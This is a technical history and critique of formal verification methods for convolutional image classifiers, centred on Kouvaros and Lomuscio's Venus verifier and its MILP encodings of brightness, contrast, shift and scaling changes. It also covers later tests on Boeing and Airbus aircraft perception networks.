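# Formal verification of convolutional perception systems at Imperial College London

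## Before 2018: proving that small pixel noise cannot change a label

Formal verification of a neural network means proving mathematically that its output has a stated property for every input in a stated set. For image classifiers, the usual property is stability, which means that a small change to an image should not change its label. Stability matters because a car's or an aircraft's perception system passes its labels to the steering software, and researchers had found that changes too slight for a person to notice can alter the label given by an otherwise accurate classifier. Most verification methods of 2017 and early 2018 dealt with small changes to each pixel's value, made independently of its neighbours. In *Formal Verification of CNN-based Perception Systems*, Panagiotis Kouvaros and Alessio Lomuscio (2018) proposed proving stability under changes that cameras produce in use, such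 as brighter light, lower contrast, or a shift in an object's position or apparent size.

Both men worked at Imperial College London, where Lomuscio had supervised Kouvaros's doctorate. The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) part-funded the paper through its Assured Autonomy programme, on which Kouvaros held posts from 2018 to 2023, according to his *Curriculum Vitae*. Both later took roles at Safe Intelligence, a venture-backed Imperial spinout that helps customers build and check machine-learning systems. Imperial's *I-X Research Presentations* lists Lomuscio as the company's founder and chief technology officer, and the University of Limassol's *Dr Panagiotis Kouvaros* page lists Kouvaros as a co-founder. They therefore have a commercial as well as an academic interest in verification.

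### How a network labels an image

A computer represents a greyscale image as a grid of numbers, one per pixel, often from 0 for black to 1 for white. A convolutional neural network (CNN) turns this grid into a label through a series of layers. The early layers apply the same small grid of weights, called a filter, across the whole image. At each position, the layer multiplies the weights by the numbers under them, adds up the products and adds a constant. *AI2* (Gehr, Mirman and colleagues, 2018) gives an example with a 2 × 2 filter whose top row is 1 and 0, whose bottom row is −1 and 2, and whose constant is 1. For a patch with top row 0 and 4 and bottom row −1 and 0, the result is 0 + 0 + 1 + 0 + 1 = 2. For a patch with top row 2 and 1 and bottom row 1 and −2, it is 2 + 0 − 1 − 4 + 1 = −2.

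Each result then passes through a ReLU, the function max(0, x), which leaves the 2 as it is and turns the −2 into 0. Max-pooling shrinks the grid by keeping only the largest number in each small block, so a block holding 2, 7, 0 and 4 becomes a single 7. The last layers are fully connected, so each node takes a weighted sum of all the numbers in the layer before. The final layer produces one score per label, and the network outputs the label with the highest score. The weights are learned from labelled pictures, not written by engineers, and an engineer can learn very little by reading them.

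Proofs are possible because a ReLU has only two modes. It either passes its input on or outputs 0. Once we fix the mode of every ReLU and which input is largest in each max-pooling block, the whole network becomes one linear function, which is easy to reason about. The difficulty is that a network with 300 ReLUs has up to 2^300 combinations of modes.

### Testing a sample and proving a claim

A toy network with two pixels, x1 and x2, shows how a proof differs from a test. Label A always scores 0.05, and label B scores ReLU(x2 − x1 − 0.5). For the image (0.2, 0.6), B scores ReLU(−0.1) = 0, so the network's label is A. Adding 0.3 to both pixels gives a brighter image, (0.5, 0.9). Testing the network on this image shows that the label is still A, because the difference between the pixels is still 0.4 and B still scores 0. Any amount added to both pixels cancels in x2 − x1, which proves that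 the label stays A for all of the infinitely many images brightened this way, without running the network on any of them.

If the two pixels can change independently, a small change can flip the label. Subtracting 0.1 from the first pixel and adding 0.1 to the second gives the image (0.1, 0.7), for which B scores 0.1 and wins. In general, changes of up to ε per pixel can raise B's score to 2ε − 0.1, so the label can flip as soon as ε exceeds 0.075.

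Changes of this kind are called norm-bounded noise. Each pixel may change independently by at most a fixed amount ε. The norm here, L∞ (read "L-infinity"), measures the largest change to any single pixel. A network is locally robust at an image if it gives that image the same label under every change in a stated set. The toy network is locally robust at (0.2, 0.6) when the set contains all brightenings, but not when it contains all noise up to 0.1. The image (0.1, 0.7) is a counterexample, which is an image that a change in the set can produce but that the network labels differently.

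Real networks do not cancel so conveniently, so proving robustness takes a program, called a verifier. A verifier is sound if it never declares a network robust when it is not. It is complete if, given enough time, it always either proves robustness or finds a real failure. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, because a program that always answers "don't know" is sound. In 2017 the hard part was achieving both on a network of useful size.

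### Exact solvers and fast approximations

Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, built a complete method by extending simplex, a standard procedure for solving systems of linear inequalities. Their program, also called Reluplex, hunts for a violation. It takes the equations of the network, the allowed inputs and the opposite of the desired property, and looks for numbers that satisfy them all. Each ReLU becomes two variables, one for the number going in and one for the number coming out. *Conv-Reluplex* (2026), a later framework for CNNs, *Conv-Reluplex* (2026)

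 describes the central trick: the two variables may disagree for a while, and the algorithm repairs them as it goes. Only when it has had to repair the same ReLU several times (five, in the experiments of Katz and colleagues) does it split the problem in two, with that ReLU passing its input in one branch and outputting 0 in the other. If every branch ends in a contradiction, no violation exists and the property holds.

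The test case was a set of 45 networks from a prototype collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Each network had 300 ReLUs and took five numbers as input, such as the distance and speed of the other aircraft. One property, about intruders that are far away and slow, took about 110 hours to prove across 41 of the networks, and the solver ran out of time on the other four. Some of that slowness is unavoidable, since Katz and colleagues also proved that the problem is NP-complete, so all known methods take exponential time in the worst case. They also cautioned that, although the algorithm is sound, their program used floating-point arithmetic for speed. They kept rounding errors small but could not guarantee that these would never cause a wrong answer.

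Photographs have far more than five inputs. Even the tiny handwritten digits in MNIST, a standard collection of test images, have 28 × 28 = 784 pixels. Reluplex also did not support convolutional layers. Gehr and colleagues gave up completeness to handle larger, convolutional networks. Their analyser, AI2, uses abstract interpretation, a technique from the checking of ordinary software. It replaces the set of images under study with an over-approximation, a simpler set that contains all of them and possibly others. AI2 passes this set through the network layer by layer. At each ReLU, it splits the set at zero, processes the two pieces separately and encloses the results in a new set, which may again include extra points. If every point in the final set has the same winning label, so does every image in the original set.

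The choice of shape can decide whether a proof succeeds, as the toy network shows. Suppose the brightening can be anything from 0 to 0.3. The crudest shape, a box, gives only a separate range for each pixel, 0.2 to 0.5 for x1 and 0.6 to 0.9 for x2. Because it ignores the fact that the pixels change together, it allows a difference of 0.7 and a score of 0.2 for B, so the proof fails although the network is robust. A zonotope is a shape that can represent such links between pixels. It keeps the difference at exactly 0.4, and the proof succeeds. Gehr and colleagues found the same gap on an MNIST network, where zonotopes proved 80% of the robustness claims for two mid-sized ranges of change and boxes proved none.

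AI2 handled CNNs with 53,000 neurons, taking at most a minute and a half per property for MNIST digits and at most an hour for small colour photographs. On the largest fully connected network in the comparison, it proved 45 of 60 properties within the one-hour limit. Reluplex proved none, though it did find some counterexamples, which a complete solver is also meant to do. The samples were small, with ten images per collection. When AI2 fails to prove a property, the user cannot tell whether the network is fragile or the shape was too loose.

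In the test that Gehr and colleagues called "brightening", every pixel already close to white could rise towards white by its own separate amount, so the test was noise in one direction. One picture of an 8 had 84 such pixels, which allowed more than 10^1154 possible images. They argued that a shadow brightens or darkens only part of a scene, which is a fair reason for the choice, but robustness to such changes is a different property from robustness to a lamp coming on. Other verifiers of the time, where they dealt with images, also checked variations in pixels and not transformations, as Kouvaros and Lomuscio noted. *Verification of Non-linear Specifications for Neural Networks* (2019) described verification as still mainly limited to invariance, the requirement that a network's output stay the same under a given class of changes, and gave norm-bounded noise as an example.

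### Changes that a camera makes

Two groups had already gone beyond pixel noise. One of them, Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Practical Verification of Machine Learning*, checked fifteen vision systems, including self-driving models and commercial image-recognition services, against twelve transformations such as rotation, blur, brightness and contrast. Their tool, VeriVis, relies on rounding to reduce infinitely many possible settings to a finite number. Because pixels are stored as whole numbers from 0 to 255, 511 brightness settings are enough to produce every distinct picture. Rotating a 299 × 299 image by up to two degrees either way requires at most 95,496 settings. VeriVis runs the network on every resulting picture. It found thousands of failures, and proved that an average of 31.7% of the test images had none.

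Kouvaros and Lomuscio called this approach a heuristic search for counterexamples and "necessarily incomplete", but that description does not fit well with the method Pei and colleagues describe. If the list contains every distinct rounded image, running the network on the whole list is a proof for that set, and it does not require access to the network's weights. The method's weakness is the amount of computation it can require, because it runs the network once per image, and for shearing the number of images can grow with the cube of the number of pixels.

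The other group supplied a specification but no tool. In *Formal Specification for Deep Neural Networks*, Seshia, Desai and colleagues (2018) defined "semantic invariance", which groups inputs that mean the same thing and requires the network to give the same answer for every input in a group. For example, a car detector's output should stay the same when the car moves within the image or changes size. They doubted that anyone could write a full specification for a task that mimics human perception, since nobody can define "car" in terms of pixels. Invariance avoids this problem because it only compares the network's answers with one another. A network can therefore be invariant and still be wrong. Kouvaros and Lomuscio credited them with raising the point and set out to supply the missing method.

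### The argument against noise bounds

Kouvaros and Lomuscio argue that an ε large enough to include the brightened image also includes pictures that should not have to keep the label. In an extreme case, with pixels from 0 to 1 and ε = 0.5, a blank mid-grey picture lies within the bound of every image, including a 3 and an 8. No network can label the blank picture both 3 and 8, so none can be robust at both digits. Yet a 3 is perfectly legible when its black background has brightened to mid-grey and its strokes are still white. A proof at such a bound would also cover brightening, but such a proof is often impossible, and an engineer learns nothing about brightening from its failure.

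They illustrate this with two altered versions of an MNIST digit. The brightened version is at an L∞ distance of 17.16 from the original and the version with random noise is at 16.02, so any bound large enough to include the brightened digit also includes the noisy one, whose proper label they consider less clear. They give no pixel scale, which weakens the example. L∞ distances cannot exceed 1 when pixels range from 0 to 1, so either the pixels have a wider range or the figures come from another measure. If the range is 0 to 255, both changes are less than 7% of it, and noise that faint would rarely hide a white digit on black. The toy network is a better example, because a bound that includes a brightening of 0.3 must be at least 0.3, which is four times the level at which independent noise can flip the label.

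They also claim, too strongly, that shapes like those in AI2 would have to over-approximate image transformations and so report irrelevant violations. Brightness and contrast changes need not be over-approximated at the input. They define a photometric change as one that turns each pixel value p into μp + ν, where μ sets the contrast and ν the brightness. If μ and ν each range over an interval, the resulting images form a flat parallelogram, which a zonotope describes exactly. The over-approximation comes later, at the ReLUs. Shifts and rotations are harder. Gehr and colleagues expected that a collection of zonotopes could cover them closely, but were still building the means to do it.

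### Local transformational robustness

The definition that Kouvaros and Lomuscio put in place of a noise bound starts from a transformation T with a few adjustable parameters. A photometric change has two, μ and ν. A shift also has two, the horizontal and the vertical distance. Write d for one choice of the parameters, T[d] for the transformation with that choice, and D for the range of choices under study. A network CNN is locally transformationally robust for an image im, a transformation T and a range D if

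CNN(T[d](im)) = CNN(im) for every d in D.

The set to check now has only as many dimensions as the transformation has parameters, however many pixels the image has. The range of parameter values has to be sensible, since a contrast of μ = 0 turns any picture into a uniform blank. Whether the network is robust can depend entirely on that range. Raising the contrast of the toy image multiplies the difference between its pixels, and the network labels it B once μ exceeds 1.375. The network is therefore robust for contrasts from 1 to 1.3 but not from 1 to 1.5.

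"Local" means that the property concerns a single image. A proof for one photograph of a stop sign covers every brightening of that photograph within D, but not the next frame from the same camera. Kouvaros and Lomuscio left the global version, which covers all images, for later work. Even the local version involves infinitely many values of d when brightness and contrast vary continuously. They handled these by encoding the transformation and the network together as constraints for a solver.

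## 2018: encoding brightness, contrast, shifts and scaling as constraints

Kouvaros and Lomuscio checked infinitely many brightness and contrast settings at once by rewriting the question as a mixed-integer linear program (MILP). An MILP is a set of linear equations and inequalities in which some unknowns can be any real number and others must be whole numbers. Here, these constraints describe a changed image, the network's calculations on it, and a wrong label at the end. A solver either finds values that satisfy all the constraints, which give a counterexample, or shows that no such values exist, which proves robustness.

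Part of this method already existed at Imperial. In *An approach to reachability analysis for feed-forward ReLU neural networks* (2017), Lomuscio and Maganti had encoded fully connected networks as MILPs and used Gurobi, a commercial solver, to check whether a network could ever produce a given output. They tried it on a small controller that balances a pole on a moving cart. Kouvaros and Lomuscio added constraints for convolution, max-pooling and image transformations, and named the resulting program Venus.

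### The transformation as an extra layer

Venus places the transformation in front of the network as an additional layer. The original image enters this layer as a list of known numbers, and the unknowns are the transformation's parameters. For a photometric change the constraints are

μ_min ≤ μ ≤ μ_max, ν_min ≤ ν ≤ ν_max, and p′ = μp + ν for every pixel p.

A pixel with value 0.6 becomes 0.6μ + ν, which is linear because 0.6 is a known number.

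Shifts are more awkward, because no linear formula turns a distance into the new pixel values. Kouvaros and Lomuscio list the permitted shifts and give each one a binary variable δ, an unknown that can only be 0 or 1. The binaries must add up to 1, so exactly one shift applies. The new value at row u and column v is

p′(u, v) = Σ p(u + a, v + b) · δ(a, b),

where the sum runs over all permitted shifts (a, b). Suppose three neighbouring pixels have the values 0, 0.8 and 0.3, and the image may move one pixel to the left, stay put, or move one pixel to the right. The new middle value is then 0.3δ(left) + 0.8δ(stay) + 0δ(right), and whichever binary equals 1 picks out the right number.

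Scaling works the same way, with one binary variable per permitted factor d. The layer shrinks the image (subsampling) by replacing each d × d block of pixels with its average, and enlarges it (zooming) by copying each pixel into a d × d block.

### The network and the wrong label

Convolutions and weighted sums are already linear and go into the program as they stand. Each ReLU needs one binary. If z is the number going in and y the number coming out, the constraints are

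y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, y ≤ z + Mδ, y ≤ M(1 − δ),

where M is a constant larger than any value that can occur there. With δ = 0, the constraints y ≥ z and y ≤ z force y to equal z. With δ = 1, the constraints y ≥ 0 and y ≤ 0 force y to be 0. In each case M makes the remaining upper bound too loose to matter. Engineers call this a big-M encoding.

For a max-pooling block of four numbers, x1 to x4, the output y must be at least as large as each of them, and two binaries supply the upper bounds:

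y ≤ x1 + M(δ1 + δ2)

y ≤ x2 + M(1 − δ1 + δ2)

y ≤ x3 + M(1 + δ1 − δ2)

y ≤ x4 + M(2 − δ1 − δ2)

The two binary variables form a two-digit code that selects one of the inputs. If δ1 = 1 and δ2 = 0, M disappears only from the line for x2, so y cannot exceed x2. Since y is also at least as large as every input, x2 must be the maximum. Earlier encodings used one binary variable per input, but this one needs only the base-2 logarithm of the number of inputs, rounded up. A 2 × 2 block therefore needs 2 instead of 4, and a 3 × 3 block needs 4 instead of 9. Kouvaros and Lomuscio do not report whether using fewer binary variables makes the solver faster.

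The last constraints require some other label to score at least as high as the original one. A digit classifier has ten labels, so four binary variables are enough to identify the other label. These variables allow sixteen codes, and extra constraints exclude the code for the original label and the six codes that stand for no label.

### The two-pixel network under a change of contrast

The toy network from the previous section gives label A a constant score of 0.05 and label B the score ReLU(x2 − x1 − 0.5). For the image (0.2, 0.6) at contrast μ, the pixels become 0.2μ and 0.6μ. With M = 1 and contrasts from 0.7 to 1.3, the whole program is

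0.7 ≤ μ ≤ 1.3

z = 0.4μ − 0.5

y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, y ≤ z + δ, y ≤ 1 − δ

y ≥ 0.05

The final line encodes the wrong label by requiring B to score at least as much as A. If δ = 1, then y = 0, which contradicts y ≥ 0.05. If δ = 0, then y = z, which is at most 0.4 × 1.3 − 0.5 = 0.02 and so also too small. Neither value of δ satisfies the constraints, so the network keeps label A at every contrast in the range.

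If μ can range up to 1.5, the branch with δ = 0 has solutions from μ = 1.375 upwards. Gurobi might return μ = 1.4, for which the image is (0.28, 0.84) and B scores 0.06. An engineer can run the network on that image and see the failure.

In a real network the solver cannot try every combination of binaries. Instead, it temporarily lets them take fractional values, which gives a linear program it can solve quickly. If this looser program has no solution, the solver discards all the combinations it covers. Otherwise it fixes one of the binaries at 0 and then at 1, and repeats the process in each case.

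### What the theorem covers

Theorem 1 of the 2018 paper states that a network is locally transformationally robust for an image, a transformation and a range if and only if the corresponding program has no solution. Any solution contains transformation parameters that produce an image the network mislabels. Conversely, if some permitted setting changes the label, running the network on the transformed image gives a value for every unknown, and those values satisfy all the constraints. The method would therefore be sound and complete, given exact arithmetic and enough time.

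Kouvaros and Lomuscio claim this for brightness, contrast, whole-pixel shifts and scaling, and for any finite combination of them. Their constraints support a narrower claim, for reasons they mostly do not discuss. One gap is harmless. The program counts a tie between two labels as a failure, although the network may still output the original label. This can make Venus report a nonexistent failure, but it cannot cause a false proof.

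The finite lists matter more, because if only whole-pixel shifts count, an engineer can run the network on each shifted image without a solver. The range [−9, 9]², which allows shifts of up to nine pixels in each direction, contains 19 × 19 = 361 shifts. Using a graphics processor, Pei and colleagues checked 400 shifts per image this way in an average of 8.6 seconds on VGG-19, a far larger network for colour photographs. The solver is much more useful when brightness and contrast change together. By Pei and colleagues' counting method, contrasts from 0.5 to 2 give up to 32,512 distinct settings and brightness changes of up to 100 grey levels give 200, so checking every combination could take 6.5 million runs.

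A real object can also move by half a pixel. Each new pixel is then interpolated, or blended from its neighbours. Kouvaros and Lomuscio found that encoding interpolation exactly took too many binary variables, so they added a noise layer after the transformation that lets each pixel's value change independently by up to ρ. If ρ is large enough, the layer covers every interpolated image, and a proof is still valid. But a counterexample may be spurious, because the solver can choose noise that no shift would produce. The proof of Theorem 1 leaves out this layer, and adding it makes the method incomplete for in-between positions.

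The necessary ρ is also large. Moving a sharp edge between black (0) and white (1) by half a pixel produces a grey of 0.5, so ρ must be at least 0.5. At that value, a blank grey picture is within ρ of every image, which is the objection Kouvaros and Lomuscio raised against noise bounds. They suggest setting ρ to "the variance of the image". If they mean the statistical variance and pixels run from 0 to 1, ρ would never exceed 0.25, and the layer would miss some of the images it is meant to cover.

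Combining transformations can make the constraints nonlinear. After a shift, a pixel's value is an unknown that depends on the shift. A contrast change then multiplies this unknown by μ, which is also unknown, and the product of two unknowns is not linear. When one of them is binary, a standard technique replaces the product with a few extra inequalities, but the paper does not give them. Venus generated images from combined transformations, so it presumably handled such products somehow.

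The constraints also don't keep pixels within their valid range. A camera cannot record anything brighter than white, so a real image clips at 1. At a contrast of 2.3, the toy image becomes (0.46, 1.38) in the program, and the network labels it B. The clipped image is (0.46, 1), for which B scores only 0.04, and the label stays A. For a contrast range of 2.3 to 2.4, Venus would report a failure even though every image a camera could record keeps its label. Clipping might cause a failure in another network, and Venus would miss it. *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake, 2017) avoided this for pixel noise by requiring every changed image to stay within the valid range.

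Finally, the theorem assumes a well-chosen M and exact arithmetic. With M = 0.04, the constraint y ≤ M(1 − δ) would cap B's score at 0.04, hide the failure at μ = 1.4 and yield a false proof. A huge M can also produce errors, because solvers accept binary values slightly away from 0 or 1. If δ may be 0.00001 and M is 10,000, then y may exceed z by 0.1, enough to create a false counterexample at μ = 1.3. Lomuscio and Maganti had warned that rounding could make an unsafe network look safe. They allowed small errors between layers, had the solver minimise their sum, and capped it at a millionth for most problems. The 2018 constraints include no such allowance.

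### The test on handwritten digits

Kouvaros and Lomuscio tested Venus on a CNN with 1,481 nodes, trained on the MNIST digits. It had one convolutional layer with three 15 × 15 filters and 2 × 2 pooling, followed by an output layer of ten nodes. Its accuracy was 93%, whereas simple CNNs exceed 98% on MNIST. They chose 100 images that the network labelled correctly and gave the solver 200 seconds for each. In the selected results below, "resolved" means that Venus found a proof or a counterexample in time, and the average covers resolved images only.

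| Transformation | Range | Resolved (of 100) | Average time | Robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness and contrast | ν 0.01 to 0.03, μ 0.99 to 1.01 | 100 | 1.1 s | 2 |
| Brightness and contrast | ν 0.1 to 0.7, μ 0.5 to 1.5 | 97 | 5.5 s | 0 |
| Shift | up to 1 pixel each way | 5 | 48 s | 0 |
| Shift | up to 3 pixels each way | 63 | 15 s | 0 |
| Shift | up to 9 pixels each way | 90 | 20 s | 0 |
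| Subsampling | factors 2 to 3 | 97 | 2 s | 0 |
| Subsampling | factors 2 to 9 | 96 | 3 s | 7 |
| Zooming | factors 2 to 7 | 97 | 4 s | 2 |
| Zooming | factors 2 to 9 | 96 | 3 s | 7 |

Surprisingly, Venus resolved far more images when the permitted shifts were larger. Kouvaros and Lomuscio attribute this to optimisations that Gurobi can apply only in some cases. A simpler explanation is that a larger range contains more failures, and the solver can stop at the first one it finds, whereas a proof has to rule out every branch. Across all twenty ranges in the experiment, Venus resolved 1,782 of 2,000 cases, and only 42 of those were proofs of robustness. The experiment therefore shows that Venus can find failures, but gives little evidence that it can prove robustness, which is the reason for using a complete verifier.

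Some of the 42 are also doubtful. An image that keeps its label for all factors from 2 to 9 must keep it for factors 2 and 3. For subsampling, Venus found seven images robust for factors 2 to 9. For factors 2 and 3, it found none and left only three unresolved, so at most three could be robust. The zooming results conflict in the same way, since seven images are robust for factors 2 to 9 but at most five can be for factors 2 to 7. These numbers cannot all be right if the experiment used the same 100 images throughout, as its description suggests. The paper does not explain the discrepancy.

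Kouvaros and Lomuscio concluded that the network was brittle even under small changes, and that an analysis like this would count against using it in a safety-critical system. But the scaling changes were large. The lowest factor was 2, and averaging a 28 × 28 digit over 9 × 9 blocks leaves an unreadable image about three pixels wide and three pixels high. The zooming formula, taken literally, enlarges the top left corner of the image. At a factor of 9 or more, that corner is usually plain background, and a network that receives the same black image for every digit can classify only one of them correctly. Large shifts have a similar flaw, because a shift of nine pixels pushes part of most digits out of the frame.

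The brightness result is harder to dismiss but also harder to interpret. A contrast change of 1% with a brightness change of at most 0.03 should barely be visible, yet 98 of 100 images failed. The noise layer may have caused the failures instead of the lighting change, because Venus includes it in every network it builds and the paper does not give the ρ used in the tests. The paper also does not say which interval is contrast and which is brightness. If the smaller numbers were the contrast, every digit would have been almost blank, which would explain the failures but make the test pointless.

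In a separate experiment, Kouvaros and Lomuscio used Venus to improve a network. A CNN trained on the 60,000 ordinary MNIST images labelled only 19% of transformed digits correctly, compared with about 10% for guessing. After they added more than 10,000 transformed images generated with Venus to the training set and retrained the network, its accuracy rose to 26%. They did not compare this with adding the same number of randomly transformed images, a routine step that takes much less computation, so the gain may not have depended on using a verifier. Pei and colleagues retrained a larger network on failures that their own tool had found and reported up to 60% fewer failures, even when the retraining and test images came from different pictures.

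### Size of network

After further tests with images of other sizes, Kouvaros and Lomuscio acknowledged that Venus became less effective as networks grew, and they planned to try other kinds of solver. M was probably part of the problem. Tjeng and colleagues first calculate a separate lower and upper bound for the input of each ReLU. In the toy network with contrasts from 0.7 to 1.2, that input ranges from −0.22 to −0.02. The ReLU therefore always outputs 0 and needs no binary variable, which makes the proof immediate. On an MNIST network with 4,804 ReLUs, an average of only about 121 could be in either mode. When Tjeng and colleagues replaced the two bounds with a single symmetric M for each ReLU, the average time per image rose from 3.5 seconds to about 4,600 seconds.

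With the tighter bounds, Tjeng and colleagues also checked a network with over 100,000 ReLUs and ran out of time on only 0.31% of the images. The check was for pixel noise, and the network had been trained to resist it, which makes verification much easier. Even so, the comparison suggests that the size limit in the 2018 experiment came partly from how Kouvaros and Lomuscio wrote the constraints. Tjeng and colleagues noted that their method could handle other changes to an image, as long as flat-sided shapes can exactly describe the set of resulting images. Brightness changes, contrast changes and whole-pixel shifts all meet that condition.

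The Imperial group rebuilt Venus soon afterwards. Botoeva, Kouvaros and colleagues (2020), in *Efficient Verification of ReLU-Based Neural Networks via Dependency Analysis*, used the mode of one ReLU to determine the modes of others, leaving the solver fewer combinations to search. They also split the set of inputs into smaller pieces and calculated bounds for each neuron. Later results for Venus come from this version and its successors, so they do not show what the 2018 program could do. The size limit has eased, but Durand, Gariel and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies*, which Kouvaros and Lomuscio co-wrote, still describe complete verifiers such as Venus as limited to small networks.

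## 2021 to 2023: tests on Boeing aircraft networks

Kouvaros and Lomuscio chose brightness, shifts and scaling in 2018 because a self-driving vehicle has to recognise an object whatever the light, the camera angle and the distance. They also noted that aviation certification already allows formal methods, under a standard known as DO-333 in the United States and ED-216 in Europe, and they expected autonomous systems to need something similar.

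DO-333 is a limited precedent because it lets a manufacturer replace some tests with a proof that a program meets its written requirements. As Seshia and colleagues had argued, nobody can write the full requirements of a program that recognises cars. The 2018 evidence also had no direct connection to vehicles, since it came from a network that reads handwritten digits. Boeing supplied more realistic networks through DARPA's Assured Autonomy programme.

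### Making Venus faster

These networks were far too large for the 2018 program, but by then Botoeva and colleagues had improved Venus by making it use dependencies between ReLUs. Suppose two ReLUs output a and b, and a ReLU in the next layer receives a − b. That input may be positive or negative, so the later ReLU could be in either mode. But if b is 0, the input is a, which is never negative, so the later ReLU must pass it on. The second ReLU and the later one have four combinations of modes, and this dependency removes one of them, which cuts the whole search by a quarter.

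In *Towards Scalable Complete Verification of Relu Neural Networks via Dependency-based Branching* (2021), Kouvaros and Lomuscio used the same dependencies to decide where to divide a problem. Venus picks the ReLU whose mode determines the modes of the most other ReLUs, creates one smaller problem for each of its two modes, and repeats. Kouvaros and Lomuscio reported a 145% performance gain over the best complete verifiers, though only on fully connected networks.

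Later versions of Venus also try bound propagation, which takes less computation, before they call the solver. This method computes a range for each neuron, layer by layer, and ends with a lower bound on the original label's lead over a rival. If the bound is above zero, Venus has proved that the rival cannot overtake the original label. Otherwise, it splits the problem on another ReLU, a procedure known as branch and bound, and passes only the cases that remain unresolved to Gurobi.

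In *Dynamic Back-Substitution in Bound-Propagation-Based Neural Network Verification* (2025), Kouvaros, Brückner and colleagues cut the time for calculating these bounds by up to about 40% on large networks. But on ResNet18, a standard image classifier with 11.7 million parameters, Venus still ran out of time on 16 of 50 test problems when brightness could change by 0.001, and proved robustness in the other 34. At 0.01 it ran out of time on all 50.

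### 2021: naming obstacles

In *Formal Analysis of Neural Network-based Systems in the Aircraft Domain* (2021), Kouvaros, Kyono and colleagues tested a Boeing network that classifies objects an aircraft approaches. Boeing trained it on pictures of vehicles and people. If neither label scores above its threshold, the network reports a novel object. Boeing tested this with pictures of aeroplanes. The network has about 100,000 neurons and takes colour images of 255 × 255 pixels (195,075 input values). Boeing set the thresholds to balance a false-alarm rate of 20% against an overall error rate of 30%, so the network was not a finished product.

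At first Venus ran out of memory or time before it had finished generating the constraints. The group fixed this by exploiting the fact that each neuron in a convolutional layer depends only on a small patch of the previous layer. They then ran Venus on 20 images chosen at random from those the network labelled correctly, with a two-hour limit for each.

| Noise bound ε | Robust | Not robust | Out of time |
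|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.001 | 6 | 2 | 12 |
| 0.01 | 0 | 10 | 10 |

The paper gives no pixel scale. If values run from 0 to 1, one step on an 8-bit camera is 1/255, or about 0.004, so every proof in the table covers changes smaller than one step. At 0.01, about two and a half steps, Venus proved nothing and found failures for half the images. In one of them, noise too faint to notice made the network classify a vehicle as a novel object. A longer time limit would allow Venus to settle the remaining images, though the time needed could be enormous. Kouvaros and colleagues say Venus would certify these images, but some may have counterexamples.

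All of this concerns norm-bounded noise, which the 2018 paper had called inadequate. The study did not use the 2018 encoding of brightness and contrast, but listed these changes and rotation as future work. It also covered a second Boeing network, which predicts collisions during landing from eight numbers about two vehicles rather than from images.

### 2023: finding the runway

*Verification of Semantic Key Point Detection for Aircraft Pose Estimation* (Kouvaros, Leofante and colleagues, 2023) again considers brightness and contrast, this time for a Boeing prototype that helps an autonomous aircraft to land. The prototype works out the aircraft's pose, meaning its position and orientation, from a camera fixed to the aircraft. A neural network finds 16 points in the picture whose real coordinates are known: the four corners of the runway, four points on the threshold marking and eight on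 the touchdown markings. A standard geometric procedure, Perspective-n-Point, then calculates where the camera must be for the points to appear there.

The network is a U-Net, a design that shrinks an image and then enlarges it to classify every pixel. This one has 75 layers, about 2 million parameters and about 1.6 million non-linear elements. Its input is a greyscale image of 112 × 112 pixels, reduced from 4000 × 3096. It produces one heatmap for each of the 16 points, and the pixel with the highest value is its estimate of that point's location.

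Write x₀ for the original picture and keyᵢ(x) for the network's estimate of point i in a picture x. Each of the three specifications requires

keyᵢ(x) = keyᵢ(x₀) for all 16 points

and for every picture x in a certain set. For noise, a bound ε defines the set, as before. For brightness, it contains the pictures x₀ + α, and for contrast the pictures α · x₀, with α in a given range. Venus had three hours for each of 20 randomly selected images.

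| Change | Range | Robust | Not robust | Out of time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | ±0.00005 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Brightness | ±0.0005 | 18 | 2 | 0 |
| Brightness | ±0.05 | 16 | 4 | 0 |
| Contrast | 1 ± 0.0005 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Contrast | 1 ± 0.005 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Contrast | 1 ± 0.05 | 18 | 2 | 0 |
| Noise | 10^-13 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Noise | 10^-8 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Noise | 0.001 | 0 | 8 | 12 |

The table gives corrected contrast ranges. The printed ranges are centred on 0, so the widest would multiply every pixel by a factor α between −0.05 and 0.05. The network would then have to find the runway in an image that is almost black, or completely black at α = 0. The printed numbers must be deviations from a factor of 1.

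The results at the first two noise levels mean very little. Neural networks usually run in single-precision arithmetic, where numbers just below 1 are spaced about 6 × 10^-8 apart. Rounding therefore removes noise of 10^-13 from any ordinary pixel value, and noise of 10^-8 from all but the darker pixels. Venus proved nothing at the next reported level, which is 100,000 times larger.

The brightness results are more useful, and they support the 2018 argument against noise bounds. Under brightness changes of up to 0.05 in either direction, 16 of the 20 pictures kept all their points, while no picture had a proof under noise fifty times smaller. The brightness and contrast problems were also easier to solve because each involves only one unknown, and Venus settled all 120 of them within the limit.

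An engineer may not need a solver to check these brightness changes, as with the whole-pixel shifts of 2018. On a scale from 0 to 1, a brightness range of ±0.05 contains only 25 whole grey levels, so 25 runs of the network would check them all. A solver helps most when brightness and contrast vary together, which the study did not test.

Kouvaros and colleagues conclude that the network tolerates contrast changes better than brightness changes. The comparison is uneven because raising the contrast by 5% adds 0.05 to a white pixel and almost nothing to a dark one, whereas the brightness change adds 0.05 to both.

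They also tried adding noise only in small areas around the 16 points, to imitate a scene where parts are hard to see. With noise of 0.01, every picture was robust when the areas had size 2 and none when they had size 64. But 0.01 is about two and a half grey levels, and a shadow or a patch of dirt on the lens would change the pixels far more.

### A smaller network at Airbus

Elboher, Elsaleh and colleagues (2024), at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem and Airbus, used a much smaller network, which allowed them to test far larger changes. *Robustness Assessment of a Runway Object Classifier for Safe Aircraft Taxiing* describes their tests on a prototype with about 8,000 ReLUs that labels 32 × 32 greyscale images as aircraft, vehicle, person or nothing. They used a different verifier, Marabou, and added the lighting change as an extra layer in front of the network, much as Venus does. The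 network labelled 1,145 of 1,342 images correctly, and they tested all 1,145.

They skipped about 60% of the runs by inferring the results from other runs. A network that is robust to a large range is robust to every smaller range inside it, and a failure in a small range is also a failure in any larger range that contains it.

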